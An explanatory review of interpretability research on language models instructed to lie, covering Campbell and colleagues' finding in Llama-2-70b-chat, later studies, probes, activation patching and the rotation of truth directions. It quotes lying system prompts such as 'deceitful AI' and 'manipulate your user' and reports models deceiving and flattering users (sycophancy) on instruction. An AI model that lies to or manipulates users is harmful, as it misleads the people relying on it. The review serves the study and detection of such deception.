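# Truth directions in language models told to lie: similar in earlier layers, opposite in later ones

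## How truth is read from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. For some years researchers have tried to tell from these numbers whether a statement is true, regardless of what the model writes about it. In many models, the activations for true statements are separated from those for false ones along a particular direction, called the model's truth direction.

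Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, instructed Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat to lie about simple true-false statements. They compared the model's truth direction under this instruction with its truth direction under an instruction to be honest. The two directions matched in the earlier layers and pointed opposite ways in later ones. They took this as possible evidence that the earlier layers hold a representation of truth that does not depend on context. How well the result supports that inference depends on exactly what was compared to judge the directions matching or opposite.

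### Layers, the residual stream and the last token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that appears often in this research, has 32 of them. For every token in the text the model keeps one vector (4,096 numbers in that model), and each layer adds something to it. This vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as a running sum:

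h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention output + MLP output), summed over layers 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the model's starting vector for that token. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP, a small network inside each layer, processes each position's vector separately. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Since layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

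Attention consists of many heads working in parallel, and each computes a small vector that the model then projects into the residual stream. In Llama-2-70b-chat, the stream has 8,192 numbers and each of a layer's 64 heads produces 128. Campbell and colleagues measured these head outputs, whereas Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, measured the stream. Each head adds one contribution at one layer to everything the stream has accumulated, so a reversal in some heads need not produce a reversal in the stream.

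Researchers must also choose which token position to read. Attention in these models lets a token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the vector at the final position can reflect the whole input. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, therefore take their activations there, as do most other researchers. If all prompts end in the same token, h_0 at that position is identical for true and false statements, so any difference in later layers must come through attention.

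"The last token" can mean two places. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read activations at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. Campbell and colleagues read them at the end of the whole prompt, where they had written the start of the model's answer so that the next token should be "True" or "False". A vector at that second place probably contains a lot of information about the coming answer as well as the statement.

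### Two ways to fit a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. One runs the model on some hundreds of labelled statements, records the vector x at a chosen layer and position, and fits a rule that tells the true ones from the false ones. A linear probe has the form

p(true) = σ(w·x + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w holds one weight for each number in x and so defines a direction in the space of activations. The single number b sets the threshold.

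Logistic regression adjusts w and b to minimize the probe's error on the labelled examples. The other common method needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark call a probe built this way a mass-mean probe.

Logistic regression and the difference of averages can give different directions from the same data. Suppose the activations represent truth along one direction and another feature, such as subject matter, along a second direction that is not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression will tilt w away from the truth direction to keep the other feature from interfering, so the probe classifies statements well but w no longer matches the truth direction. The difference of averages stays on the truth direction if the other feature varies independently of truth. Marks and Tegmark prove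 that, with unlimited data and equal spread in both classes, the logistic direction is the difference of averages multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix (the table of how the activations vary together). Campbell and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues use logistic probes, while Yang and colleagues use differences of averages. Their figures for the angle between two truth directions can be compared, but should not be expected to agree to the second decimal place.

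### Four averages

The experiments on lying share a two-by-two design. The instruction is either to answer truthfully (the honest condition) or to answer falsely (the lying condition), and the statement is either true or false. At any layer and position this gives four average activations, which can be written HT, HF, LT and LF: honest-true, honest-false, lying-true and lying-false. Everything else follows by subtraction:

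- honest truth direction: d_H = HT − HF
- lying truth direction: d_L = LT − LF
- condition offset = (LT + LF)/2 − (HT + HF)/2

Note that "true" in d_L still refers to the statement. A true statement to which the lying model will answer "False" counts towards LT.

Whatever all lying prompts share, including the wording of the instruction, is present in both LT and LF, so it cancels out of d_L. The condition offset keeps that shared part. Yang and colleagues, who call the offset the Honest-Lie direction, found that trials in which the model failed to lie despite the instruction still lined up with successful lies along this direction. The offset therefore seems to follow the instruction more than the model's answer.

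### Comparing two truth directions

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions and ignores their length:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are parallel, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they are anti-parallel. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a value near 1 as the same direction up to scale, and values well below 1 as different directions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0.55, or an angle of roughly 57°, between two fitted directions. Although that angle is wide, the directions are much closer than chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. In the 128 dimensions of a head output, chance values are larger, typically around 0.1.

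Transfer accuracy is another way to answer the same question. A researcher trains a probe in the honest condition and tests it in the lying condition, or the reverse. Accuracy near 100% means that the probe still works in the new condition, and 50% is no better than chance. Accuracy far below 50% means that true and false statements are still well separated but have switched sides of the probe's boundary, so reversing the answers of a probe that is right 10% of the time makes it right 90% of the time. Poulis and colleagues instead use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is interpreted the same way (0.5 is chance, near 0 is inverted) but needs no threshold.

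An example in two dimensions, with invented numbers, shows what these measures pick up. Let each group of statements lie close to its average.

| Example | HT | HF | LT | LF | d_H | d_L | Condition offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large offset | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 10) |
| No offset | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | (−1, 10) | (1, 10) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
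| Slanted offset | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (6, 10) | (4, 10) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (5, 10) |

With the large offset, the instruction to lie moves every activation by 10 units, five times the distance between true and false statements. The same true statement is at (1, 0) in the honest condition and (1, 10) in the lying condition. The cosine between these whole activations is about 0.10, so they are almost orthogonal, yet d_H and d_L are identical. A probe trained on the honest data classifies a statement as true when its first coordinate is positive, and it makes no mistakes in the lying condition.

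In the case with no offset, d_H and d_L are anti-parallel, and the honest probe misclassifies every statement in the lying condition. Yet the whole activations for a true statement, (1, 10) and (−1, 10), have a cosine of 0.98, so comparing only those would suggest that lying changes almost nothing. "The representations are similar" can therefore be a claim about truth directions or about whole activations, and neither implies the other. The finding in Llama-2-70b-chat concerns truth directions.

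The slanted offset can lower transfer accuracy even though the truth direction is unchanged. The truth directions are parallel again, but part of the offset runs along them, so the first coordinate is positive for every statement in the lying condition. The honest probe classifies all of them as true and scores 50% because its threshold is in the wrong place. Subtracting each condition's average before applying the probe fixes this, and AUROC is perfect even without that correction. A transfer accuracy near 50% is therefore weak evidence that a truth direction has changed, unless one knows how the researchers centred their data. Accuracy near 0% is much stronger evidence, since a misplaced threshold alone cannot push accuracy on a balanced test far below 50%.

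### Ignorance and lying

A model can produce a falsehood because it learned no answer or a wrong one in training. It can also produce one even when its activations correctly separate true statements from false ones. Campbell and colleagues adopt two terms from earlier work to distinguish these cases: a truthful model avoids asserting false statements, and an honest model avoids asserting statements it does not "believe". A falsehood counts as a lie only if the model asserts it without "believing" it.

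A long series of wrong answers can show whether a model is lying or mistaken, though a single one can't. Someone guessing at true-false questions is right about half the time, so a model that gets only 5% right, and answers the same questions correctly when told to be honest, must have distinguished true from false on nearly all of them.

The argument works only for statements that the model can reliably tell are true or false, so researchers choose easy ones. Campbell and colleagues kept only statements that a smaller model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answered correctly with a probability above 0.85. With harder statements, the averages LT and LF would mix successful lies with honest mistakes and failed lies.

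Yang and colleagues studied ignorance as a contrast to lying. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted the question as known if at least eight were right and unknown if at least eight were wrong. A linear classifier separated true from false well for known questions but less well for unknown ones. In a projection onto the main axes of variation, the later-layer activations for unknown questions formed curved shapes instead of two clusters. They point out that the cosine between two conditions' truth directions loses much of its meaning when one condition has no well-defined truth direction.

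Instructed lies are convenient to study because a researcher can hold the statement fixed, change only the instruction, and know for every trial which answer would be the lie. But they are lies only in a limited sense, since the person who wrote the instruction is not deceived. Marks and Tegmark classify a wrong answer given on request as "compliance", which they distinguish from both truth and deception. Campbell and colleagues describe their own setting as a toy scenario, and name swaying a reader's political beliefs or selling a product as more realistic cases.

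### Presence and use

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give several reasons for this distinction. Later layers may never use this information, which can be left over from earlier processing. A sufficiently flexible probe can also fit noise, which can be checked by training the probe on random labels and measuring its accuracy.

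The remaining reason, which matters most for lying, is that a probe may pick up a property that only correlates with truth in its training data. In the honest condition, the model's intended answer is always such a property. The model is about to call true exactly the statements that are true, so truth and the intended answer have identical labels, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes of its own honest trials. A probe trained only on honest data could be detecting either one, and even perfect accuracy on that data wouldn't show which.

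Researchers test whether a model uses the information in an activation by changing that activation. In activation patching, they save an activation from a run on one prompt, insert it at the same place in a run on another prompt, and see whether the answer changes. If activations from an honest run restore the correct answer in a lying run, they are sufficient for that answer. Patching from the lying run into the honest one tests which activations are necessary for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains this distinction.

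## The original finding in Llama-2-70b-chat

In a paper presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, Campbell and colleagues investigated which parts of Llama-2-70b-chat are responsible when it lies on instruction. They compared truth directions and also changed the model's activations to see which layers and attention heads determine whether it answers truthfully.

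### Getting the model to lie

The statements come from a dataset that Azaria and Mitchell built for research on truth in activations, described in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). It has 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they turned tables of properties into true sentences, such as one that gives hydrogen's atomic number as 1. They made false sentences by using the value from another row, such as 34 for hydrogen's atomic number. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each one, such as "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density", and two people checked the results.

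Campbell and colleagues used only the easy sentences, filtered as described above. Each prompt had three parts. The system prompt, a general instruction placed before the conversation, told the model to be honest or to lie. The user's question then asked whether one of the sentences was true or false. The third part was a prefix, the opening words of the model's answer, which Campbell and colleagues wrote for it. Their main honest system prompt was Meta's standard one for Llama 2. One of the eight lying prompts described the model as a deceitful AI that always gives wrong answers, and others asked for answers in a "lying", "deceptive" or "inaccurate" manner.

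They needed the prefix because they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. Without a prefix, a model told to lie tended to answer "False!" at once when the statement was true, but when the statement was false, it tended to begin with a remark such as "That's simple!" before calling the statement true. Scoring only the next token therefore made the model look biased towards "False". A prefix ending in "The statement is definitely" removed most of this problem, since the answer had to come next.

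With prefixes, honest prompts reached accuracies above 95%, and the best lying prompts often stayed below 5%. Accuracy under these lying prompts was low on both true and false statements, whereas a model that always answered "False" would be wrong only on the true ones and score 50% overall.

Some of the lying prompts failed. One told the model to output "True" if the statement is false and "False" if it is true, without mentioning lying. The model still got between 81% and 91% of the scientific facts right, depending on the prefix. The lying prompts also worked poorly on the 7b and 13b versions of Llama 2. So the results below describe a large model under prompts that Campbell and colleagues picked because they worked.

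### Probes on every attention head

*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) lists 80 layers for Llama-2-70b. With 64 attention heads per layer, the model has 5,120 heads. Campbell and colleagues trained two probes on each head, one under an honest system prompt and one under a lying prompt, and measured the probes' transfer accuracy and cosine similarity.

In the early-to-middle layers, a fair number of probes transferred between the honest and lying conditions with accuracies of up to about 90%, and the coefficients of honest and lying probes had very high cosine similarity. After about layer 23, the transfer accuracy of many probes fell to as low as 10%, and the coefficients became anti-parallel. Campbell and colleagues map these results for all heads but do not count how many follow the pattern. Many heads reverse, but plenty of others may carry no information about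 truth in either condition.

This is a reversal because accuracy fell to 10%, whereas a misplaced threshold, as in the slanted-offset example above, could explain a fall to 50%. Luck is unlikely to explain the 10% score. The percentages that Campbell and colleagues report for patching on scientific facts, the topic of the probe experiment, all fit a test set of 159 statements. If the probes' test set was about as large, a probe that guessed would usually score between 42% and 58%, and the worst of 5,120 such probes would score around 35%.

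Campbell and colleagues suggest that the negation happens around layers 19 to 23 of 80, or 24% to 29% of the way through the model. The same depth in a 32-layer model would be about layers 8 and 9. "Early-to-middle layers" therefore means roughly the first quarter of Llama-2-70b-chat, and the anti-parallel heads are spread over the remaining layers.

The probe experiment compares one honest prompt with one lying prompt on a single topic. Azaria and Mitchell had divided their dataset into topics so that researchers could train a classifier on some and test it on another, but Campbell and colleagues trained and tested on scientific facts alone. ChatGPT wrote both the true sentences and their opposites for this topic. Probes trained this way could pick up some feature of the opposite sentences, such as how odd they sound, along with their truth. Whatever the probes detect still changes sign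 between the two prompts, but there is more doubt about whether it is truth.

### Patching honest activations into a lying run

Campbell and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the probes find by patching head outputs from a run with the honest prompt into a run with the lying prompt, at the last 25 token positions. Both runs had the same question, statement and prefix, so those 25 tokens were identical and only the system prompt before them differed.

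They first patched all heads in five neighbouring layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%, and in tests with narrower windows layer 19 stood out. This agrees with the probes on where the change happens. But the 63% is hard to interpret, because a patch that only made the model's answers random would produce about 50%. The result is therefore stronger evidence that these layers matter for the lie than that patching them restores the truth.

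In a second experiment, Campbell and colleagues patched all the heads in layers 19 to 23 except one, repeated this for each of the 320 heads, and recorded which omissions lowered the accuracy. Most made no difference, but leaving out any one of 46 heads, 0.9% of all the heads in the model, did lower it. When they patched only these 46, accuracy on scientific facts rose to 83%, well above what patching all 320 had achieved. They suspect that some of the other heads work against the correct answer, or that patching so many at once adds noise.

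The researchers chose the 46 heads using only 50 statements, so each changed answer moved the accuracy by two percentage points. A head with a slight influence could easily have appeared to have none. The 50 statements also came from the scientific facts, so the 83% is somewhat favourable, and the other topics and prompts are a fairer test.

The table shows the lying model's accuracy before and after patching the 46 heads. The first four lying prompts come from the main test. The "inaccurate manner" prompt comes from the appendix and is one of the weakest cases. "Definitely" and "absolutely" are the last words of the two prefixes.

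| System prompt and prefix | Facts | Cities | Companies | Animals | Inventions | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceitful AI, "definitely" | 4.4% → 83.0% | 4.5% → 68.8% | 3.1% → 72.1% | 5.1% → 63.5% | 19.7% → 40.2% | 15.1% → 46.0% |
| Lying manner, "absolutely" | 2.5% → 98.1% | 2.7% → 99.1% | 0.8% → 98.4% | 5.8% → 94.2% | 7.9% → 89.0% | 19.4% → 91.4% |
| Manipulate your user, "definitely" | 2.5% → 78.0% | 2.7% → 55.4% | 1.6% → 60.5% | 2.9% → 62.0% | 12.6% → 39.4% | 9.4% → 36.7% |
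| Deceptive manner, "definitely" | 8.2% → 88.7% | 10.7% → 75.9% | 2.3% → 97.7% | 24.1% → 76.6% | 14.2% → 61.4% | 30.2% → 54.0% |
| Inaccurate manner, "definitely" | 2.5% → 44.0% | 5.4% → 52.7% | 3.1% → 29.5% | 7.3% → 39.4% | 11.8% → 35.4% | 29.5% → 36.0% |
| Honest, "definitely" (no patching) | 96.2% | 83.9% | 98.4% | 89.8% | 81.1% | 64.7% |
| Honest, "absolutely" (no patching) | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 93.7% | 89.2% |

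Patching works best with the "lying manner" prompt, even though Campbell and colleagues had selected the heads with a different system prompt and prefix. The patched model's accuracy is within five points of the honest model's on every topic, and slightly higher on chemical elements. With other prompts, patching often works only partially. Patched accuracy stays below 40% on inventions and elements with the prompt to manipulate the user, and below 50% on five of the six topics with the "inaccurate manner" prompt.

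Campbell and colleagues point out that in many of the weak cases the unpatched model already does badly, both at being honest and at lying. This is true of chemical elements, where the honest model with the "definitely" prefix gets only 64.7% right. But patching is also weak on companies, where the honest model scores 98.4% and the model told to be inaccurate scores 3.1%. Patching raises that score only to 29.5%. These 46 heads seem to account for most of the effect of some lying instructions and much less of the effect of others.

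Patching in the opposite direction, from a lying run into an honest one, gave more mixed results. With the "deceitful AI" prompt as the source, accuracy on companies fell from 98.4% to 9.3%. With the "deceptive manner" prompt, it fell only to 95.3%, and accuracy stayed at 50% or higher on every topic. Across the four prompts in the main test, accuracy ended below 50% for 14 of the 24 combinations of prompt and topic. The paper's conclusion that such interventions can "fully correct" the difference in either direction holds only for the best cases.

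Accuracy also depends heavily on how many positions are patched. With the "deceitful AI" prompt on scientific facts, patching the 46 heads at the last 25 positions gives 83.0% accuracy. This falls to 70.4% at the last 15 positions, 35.2% at the last 10 or the last 5, and 8.8% at the last position alone, only slightly above the unpatched model's 4.4%. However, Campbell and colleagues trained their probes only at the last position.

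The probing and patching results agree on which layers matter, but they measure different things. Patching shows that layers 19 to 23 affect whether the model lies, mostly through their computation at earlier tokens. It doesn't show that the reversed truth direction at the last token causes the false answer. Patching the last token may have only a weak effect because later layers attend to earlier tokens, which still carry the effect of the lying prompt, and this undoes the patch.

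### Erasing truth and writing the answer

In the appendix, Campbell and colleagues also use concept erasure to find out where the model uses information about truth. Concept erasure changes activations as little as possible while making it impossible for any linear classifier to tell two classes apart. They erased the distinction between true and false statements from five layers at a time, at the last 15 token positions, in both the honest model and the lying one. For most choices of layers, this made no noticeable difference to accuracy. Erasing the distinction in layers 19 to 23 or layers 25 to 29 had some of the largest effects.

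In a workshop abstract, Campbell and colleagues count probing, patching and concept erasure as three independent methods that point to the same five layers. The methods differ, but the researchers used the same model and topic for all three when locating those layers. The effect at layers 25 to 29 also suggests that the model still depends on information about truth after the truth directions diverge. We would expect this if the lying model still separates true from false statements there and has only reversed which side each is on.

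To find out where the model produces its answer, Campbell and colleagues used logit attribution. A logit is the score a model gives to each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Logit attribution converts what each layer's attention adds to the residual stream directly into logits, then measures how much that addition favours the correct answer over the incorrect one.

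Most of the contribution came from layers 45 to 75, with a little from layers 40 to 45 and almost none from earlier layers. Campbell and colleagues infer that the later layers mainly write the output and contain more information about the response than about truth. They expect the best representations of truth to be before layer 40.

The truth directions diverge at layer 23, about 29% of the way through the model, but most of the writing happens between 56% and 94%. The reversal is therefore not simply the model writing the word "True" or "False" into the stream. However, logit attribution only measures direct contributions, so a head at layer 23 could already encode a decision about the answer that later layers turn into a word.

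### The precedent of false worked examples

Campbell and colleagues started from *Overthinking the Truth*, in which Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied a related situation without any instruction to lie. Each prompt contained a series of worked examples followed by a new case to classify, for instance by the sentiment or topic of a text. The example labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently wrong in others, with every member of one class carrying the label of another. Models tend to continue the pattern of wrong labels, so their accuracy on the new case falls.

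Halawi and colleagues wanted to find the layer at which the wrong labels start to affect the model's predictions. A model's final step converts the residual stream into scores for the next token. They used the logit lens, which applies that step to the stream at an earlier layer, to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

Accuracy at first rose similarly across layers with correct and incorrect examples. The two curves diverged at a "critical layer", after which accuracy with incorrect examples declined. Each model's critical layers stayed nearly the same across datasets, between 13 and 14 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and from 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7b. Stopping the computation early improved accuracy with incorrect examples in all 11 models tested. In GPT-J, removing everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy with incorrect examples from 37.4% to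 47.7%, and lowered accuracy with correct ones only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

Most of this effect came from attention. Removing only the late attention heads in GPT-J helped about as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late MLPs did very little. Halawi and colleagues identified what they call false induction heads, which attend to earlier examples of the same class as the new case and raise the probability of those examples' labels. Switching off five of these heads in GPT-J closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples, averaged over 14 datasets. Switching off five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap.

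Halawi and colleagues tested whether a model might treat the wrong labels as arbitrary new names for the classes by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one sentiment dataset. With incorrect examples, stopping early no longer beat random accuracy, so the early correct predictions depended on what the original labels meant.

As in Llama-2-70b-chat, the computation starts out the same in both conditions and diverges at a particular depth, and a small set of attention heads accounts for much of the difference. Campbell and colleagues liken false examples, which implicitly instruct a model to repeat wrong labels, to a prompt that explicitly instructs it to lie. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) finds a similar process in models that learn from examples to give sums that are one too high. In both that task and the one with false examples, the model first computes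 the ordinary answer and then infers from the examples what to do with it.

The analogy is limited because Halawi and colleagues measured the accuracy of intermediate predictions and did not compare truth directions. A decline in that accuracy shows that predictions change, but not that any direction reverses. The depths also differ, since layers 13 to 17 of Llama-2-7b are 41% to 53% of the way through the model, much deeper than layer 23 of 80. They are closer to the layers where Llama-2-70b-chat starts to write its answer, probably because the logit lens can detect information only once it is in the form the model uses for its output, whereas a probe can find it earlier.

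### What Campbell and colleagues concluded

They suggest that the lying model may first estimate whether the statement is true and then negate this estimate around layers 19 to 23, which "could" explain the reversal in the probe results. In their conclusion, they infer more broadly that the similarity of honest and lying representations in early-to-middle layers "may provide evidence" that a context-invariant representation of truth ought to be found in earlier layers. However, they changed the context only by changing the system prompt. They did not vary the wording of the statements or add other text around them.

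In this setting the model lies in one word, without giving reasons or having a goal that the lie would serve. Campbell and colleagues tested only one model, but Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, and Yang and colleagues have since studied instructed lies in newer models. The probes read individual attention heads, so the reversal may not extend to the residual stream.

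Campbell and colleagues are especially cautious about identifying what reverses. In their suggestions for future work, they write that it could be a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit, something to do with the answer tokens, or "some inscrutable abstraction". If it were an "intent" bit, the probes would have been detecting the intended answer, and the parallel directions in the earlier layers would need a separate explanation.

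## Whether the reversal recurs in other models and other lies

The truth directions for the honest and lying conditions also diverge in newer models, although the best-measured case falls well short of a full reversal. Yang and colleagues compared the two conditions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using statements from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, which Campbell and colleagues had also used. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they report in most detail, the two directions are roughly parallel until around layer 9 of 32, when they start to diverge. The angle between them then grows past 90 degrees, and Yang and colleagues describe the directions as ending up "nearly opposite".

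The original probe experiment used a single lying prompt. Yang and colleagues kept one honest prompt and tested 156 lying prompts, such as "Lie on the following question" and "Give answers that oppose what is true". They also measured the residual stream, so the change is not confined to single heads. Classifiers trained separately in each condition distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, so the lying model still represents the difference, but along another direction.

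### How far the directions turn

Yang and colleagues call the change rotation and reduce it to one number for each lying prompt. If c_i is the cosine similarity between the honest and lying truth directions at layer i, that number is

r = max (c_i − c_j), with i in the first half of the layers and j in the second half

r is the highest cosine in the earlier layers minus the lowest cosine in the later ones. r is 0 if the cosine never changes and 2 if it falls from 1 to −1.

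Across the lying prompts, r averages 1.447. Since no cosine can exceed 1, the lowest late cosine must average −0.447 or less. If the directions start out parallel, the average is close to −0.447, which corresponds to an angle of about 117°, compared with 180° for a full reversal. The middle half of the prompts have an r between 1.336 and 1.595, or angles from about 110° to 127° on the same assumption. Under a typical lying prompt, then, the truth direction turns well past a right angle but stays well short of a full reversal.

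"Nearly opposite" describes two-dimensional plots better than it describes this average. Such plots show only the two axes along which the activations vary most, and two directions can be opposite along those axes but agree along others. For instance, two directions of equal length have a cosine of −0.447 if they are opposite in components that make up 72% of the squared length and identical in the other 28%. An average of r isn't enough to determine whether this happens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but because the reversal is partial, there may be some component of the truth direction that lying does not reverse.

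### Drops that arise by chance

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 16 early layers and 16 late ones, so r is the largest of 256 differences and can be high by chance. Yang and colleagues checked for this with a permutation test. They shuffled the labels "true" and "false" among the statements, recomputed both truth directions and r, and repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave an r at least as high as the real one.

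They ran the test on lying and on three other tasks. In the sycophancy task, the system prompt tells the model to agree with the user, who gives a wrong opinion about the statement. The spatial task involves no lying. Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say whether the plant is on the left or the right, from Alice's point of view or from Bob's. The two directions in this task separate "left" from "right". The last task, which they call hallucination, was meant as a control. It is the comparison of known and unknown questions described earlier, with no instruction to answer falsely.

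| Task | Prompts | Average r | Lowest late cosine, if the highest early one is 1 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | −0.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial | 20 | 1.402 | −0.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | −0.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.0003 |

Lying and the spatial task both pass the test easily, and their averages are almost the same, so a turn of this size is not specific to lying.

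Sycophancy fails the test because meaningless labels gave a drop at least as large as the real labels did in 63% of the shuffles. Yang and colleagues write that rotation is "observed in both lying and sycophancy" and that the direction ends up nearly opposite in both. Their own test does not support this for sycophancy, and an r of 1.162 would put the lowest late cosine only just past a right angle. The task design may partly explain this result. The user's opinion is always wrong, so every true statement comes with the word "False" and every false one with the word "True". The truth direction here probably also reflects which word the user wrote, which could keep the cosine below 1 from the start.

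The control has the smallest drop of the four, yet that drop is significant, so shuffled labels must produce much smaller drops there than in sycophancy. Yang and colleagues do not explain why, but chance could produce large drops in some tasks because activations vary mostly along a few axes, and so do the differences between random groups of them. If ten axes mattered equally and every layer's cosine were independent, chance alone would give an r of about 1.1. Neighbouring layers are in fact very similar, which would lower this figure.

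The overlap in statements could matter more, because both conditions contain the same statements in lying and sycophancy. Suppose a shuffle happens to put more statements about cities in one group, and the researchers apply the same shuffle to both conditions. Both directions will then partly reflect cities, and they will be parallel in the early layers, where the instruction has not yet changed much. As the instruction alters the activations in later layers, the cosine falls, so r can become large even though the shuffled labels are unrelated to truth. In the control, the two conditions contain different questions, so shuffled directions would not be expected to start out parallel. This would explain why an r of 0.881 is significant in the control but 1.162 is not in sycophancy.

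The test shows that the drop for lying is larger than arbitrary labels would produce, but not by how much. The sycophancy task uses the same statements, and if chance drops are similar in both tasks, arbitrary labels would produce most of the 1.447 drop. The cosine at a fixed late layer would be a better test statistic, because shuffled labels should not give an average far below 0 there.

### Models that do not lie when told to

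How far the directions turn seems to depend on whether the model actually lies. Yang and colleagues normally exclude trials in which the model told the truth despite the instruction. When they computed r separately for successful and failed lies, it averaged 1.448 for the successes and 1.030 for the failures. The average for failures covers only six prompts, but it still puts the late truth directions at about a right angle. With all trials included, r averages 1.291 over the 156 prompts. If the failures came only from those six prompts, this average would be about 1.43, so failed lies must also be common under the other prompts.

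Olmo-3-7B-Instruct follows lying instructions less reliably, and Yang and colleagues describe its pattern as weaker and noisier. One likely reason is that there are fewer successful lies to use in computing the average activations. They also plot the cosine for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and don't mention this problem.

*Interpretability of LLM Deception* (Yang and Buzsaki, 2025), an earlier study of 20 chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, describes three stages of lying that are common across families and sizes. The truth directions turn in the third stage, and a model's progress through that stage predicts whether it can lie. Its "W. Yang" is probably Wannan Yang, a co-author of the 2026 paper. If so, the two papers are not independent replications.

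*Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, a blog post that appears to come from the same project, describes the stages in Llama-2-7b-chat:

- At around layers 8 and 9, the activations of the honest and lying conditions separate, whatever the truth of the statement. In other words, a condition offset appears.
- At around layers 13 and 14, true and false statements separate within each condition.
- From around layers 13 to 15, the truth directions turn from parallel to orthogonal and then towards anti-parallel. By layer 19 they are opposite.

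In this model, the truth directions start to diverge at almost the same layers where true and false statements first separate clearly. The directions stay similar for perhaps a layer or two, which is weak evidence for an early representation of truth that lying leaves unchanged.

In the post's examples, the reversal was more complete in the larger models. Qwen-1.8b-chat never lied when told to, and its truth directions stayed almost parallel up to the last layer. Qwen-14b-chat lied most of the time, and its truth directions only partly reversed. Llama-3-70b, Yi-1.5-34b-chat and Gemma-2-27b all lied, and their truth directions ended up opposite. The post suggests that the angle between the directions could predict whether a model is able to lie. But Qwen-1.8b-chat gave the same kind of answers whether or not it was told to lie, so its parallel directions may only reflect that it ignored the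 instruction. The post also acknowledges that it tried only one way of asking the models to lie, so another prompt might have made the small model lie.

Larger models don't always follow instructions to lie better than smaller ones. Long and colleagues told seven models to be deceptive and to assess statements incorrectly. The table shows how often the models were right about simple affirmative statements.

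| Model | Told to be truthful | Told to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 92.2% |

Only the first two models consistently lie when told to, although Long and colleagues write that all of them "readily follow deceptive instructions". Llama-3.1-70B was still right more often than not, although it is almost nine times the size of the model that lied best. Gemma-2-2B scored close to 50% on six of the seven kinds of statement in the full test, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. A model that mostly tells the truth when told to lie can't provide a fair test of the reversal. Long and colleagues analyzed activations only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct,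 which do lie.

### Where in the model the change happens

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth directions start to diverge around 28% of the way through the model. Yang and colleagues also traced single trials through the layers, and the paths of honest answers, lies and failed lies began to separate at around the same layer. This is close to the 24% to 29% at which Campbell and colleagues placed the negation in Llama-2-70b-chat. In Llama-2-7b-chat, however, the directions start to diverge later, at 41% to 47%. Those are among the layers where Halawi and colleagues found that false worked examples begin to affect Llama-2-7b's predictions.

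To find the attention heads responsible, Yang and colleagues patched each head's average output in the lying runs into honest runs, using 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each. Most single heads had little or no effect on the answer, and those with the largest effects were concentrated in layers 13 to 15. Patching a handful of the strongest heads together produced most of the effect on the answer. The truth direction in the patched honest runs also turned away from its original position, and it turned further as the researchers added more heads, up to 30. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on the answer or the direction.

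This links the turn to the same heads that make the model lie, but it doesn't show that the turn causes the lie. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that the two seem to have a common cause. The turn must also start with some component earlier than the heads in layers 13 to 15, because the cosine starts to fall at layer 9 and a head affects only its own layer and later ones.

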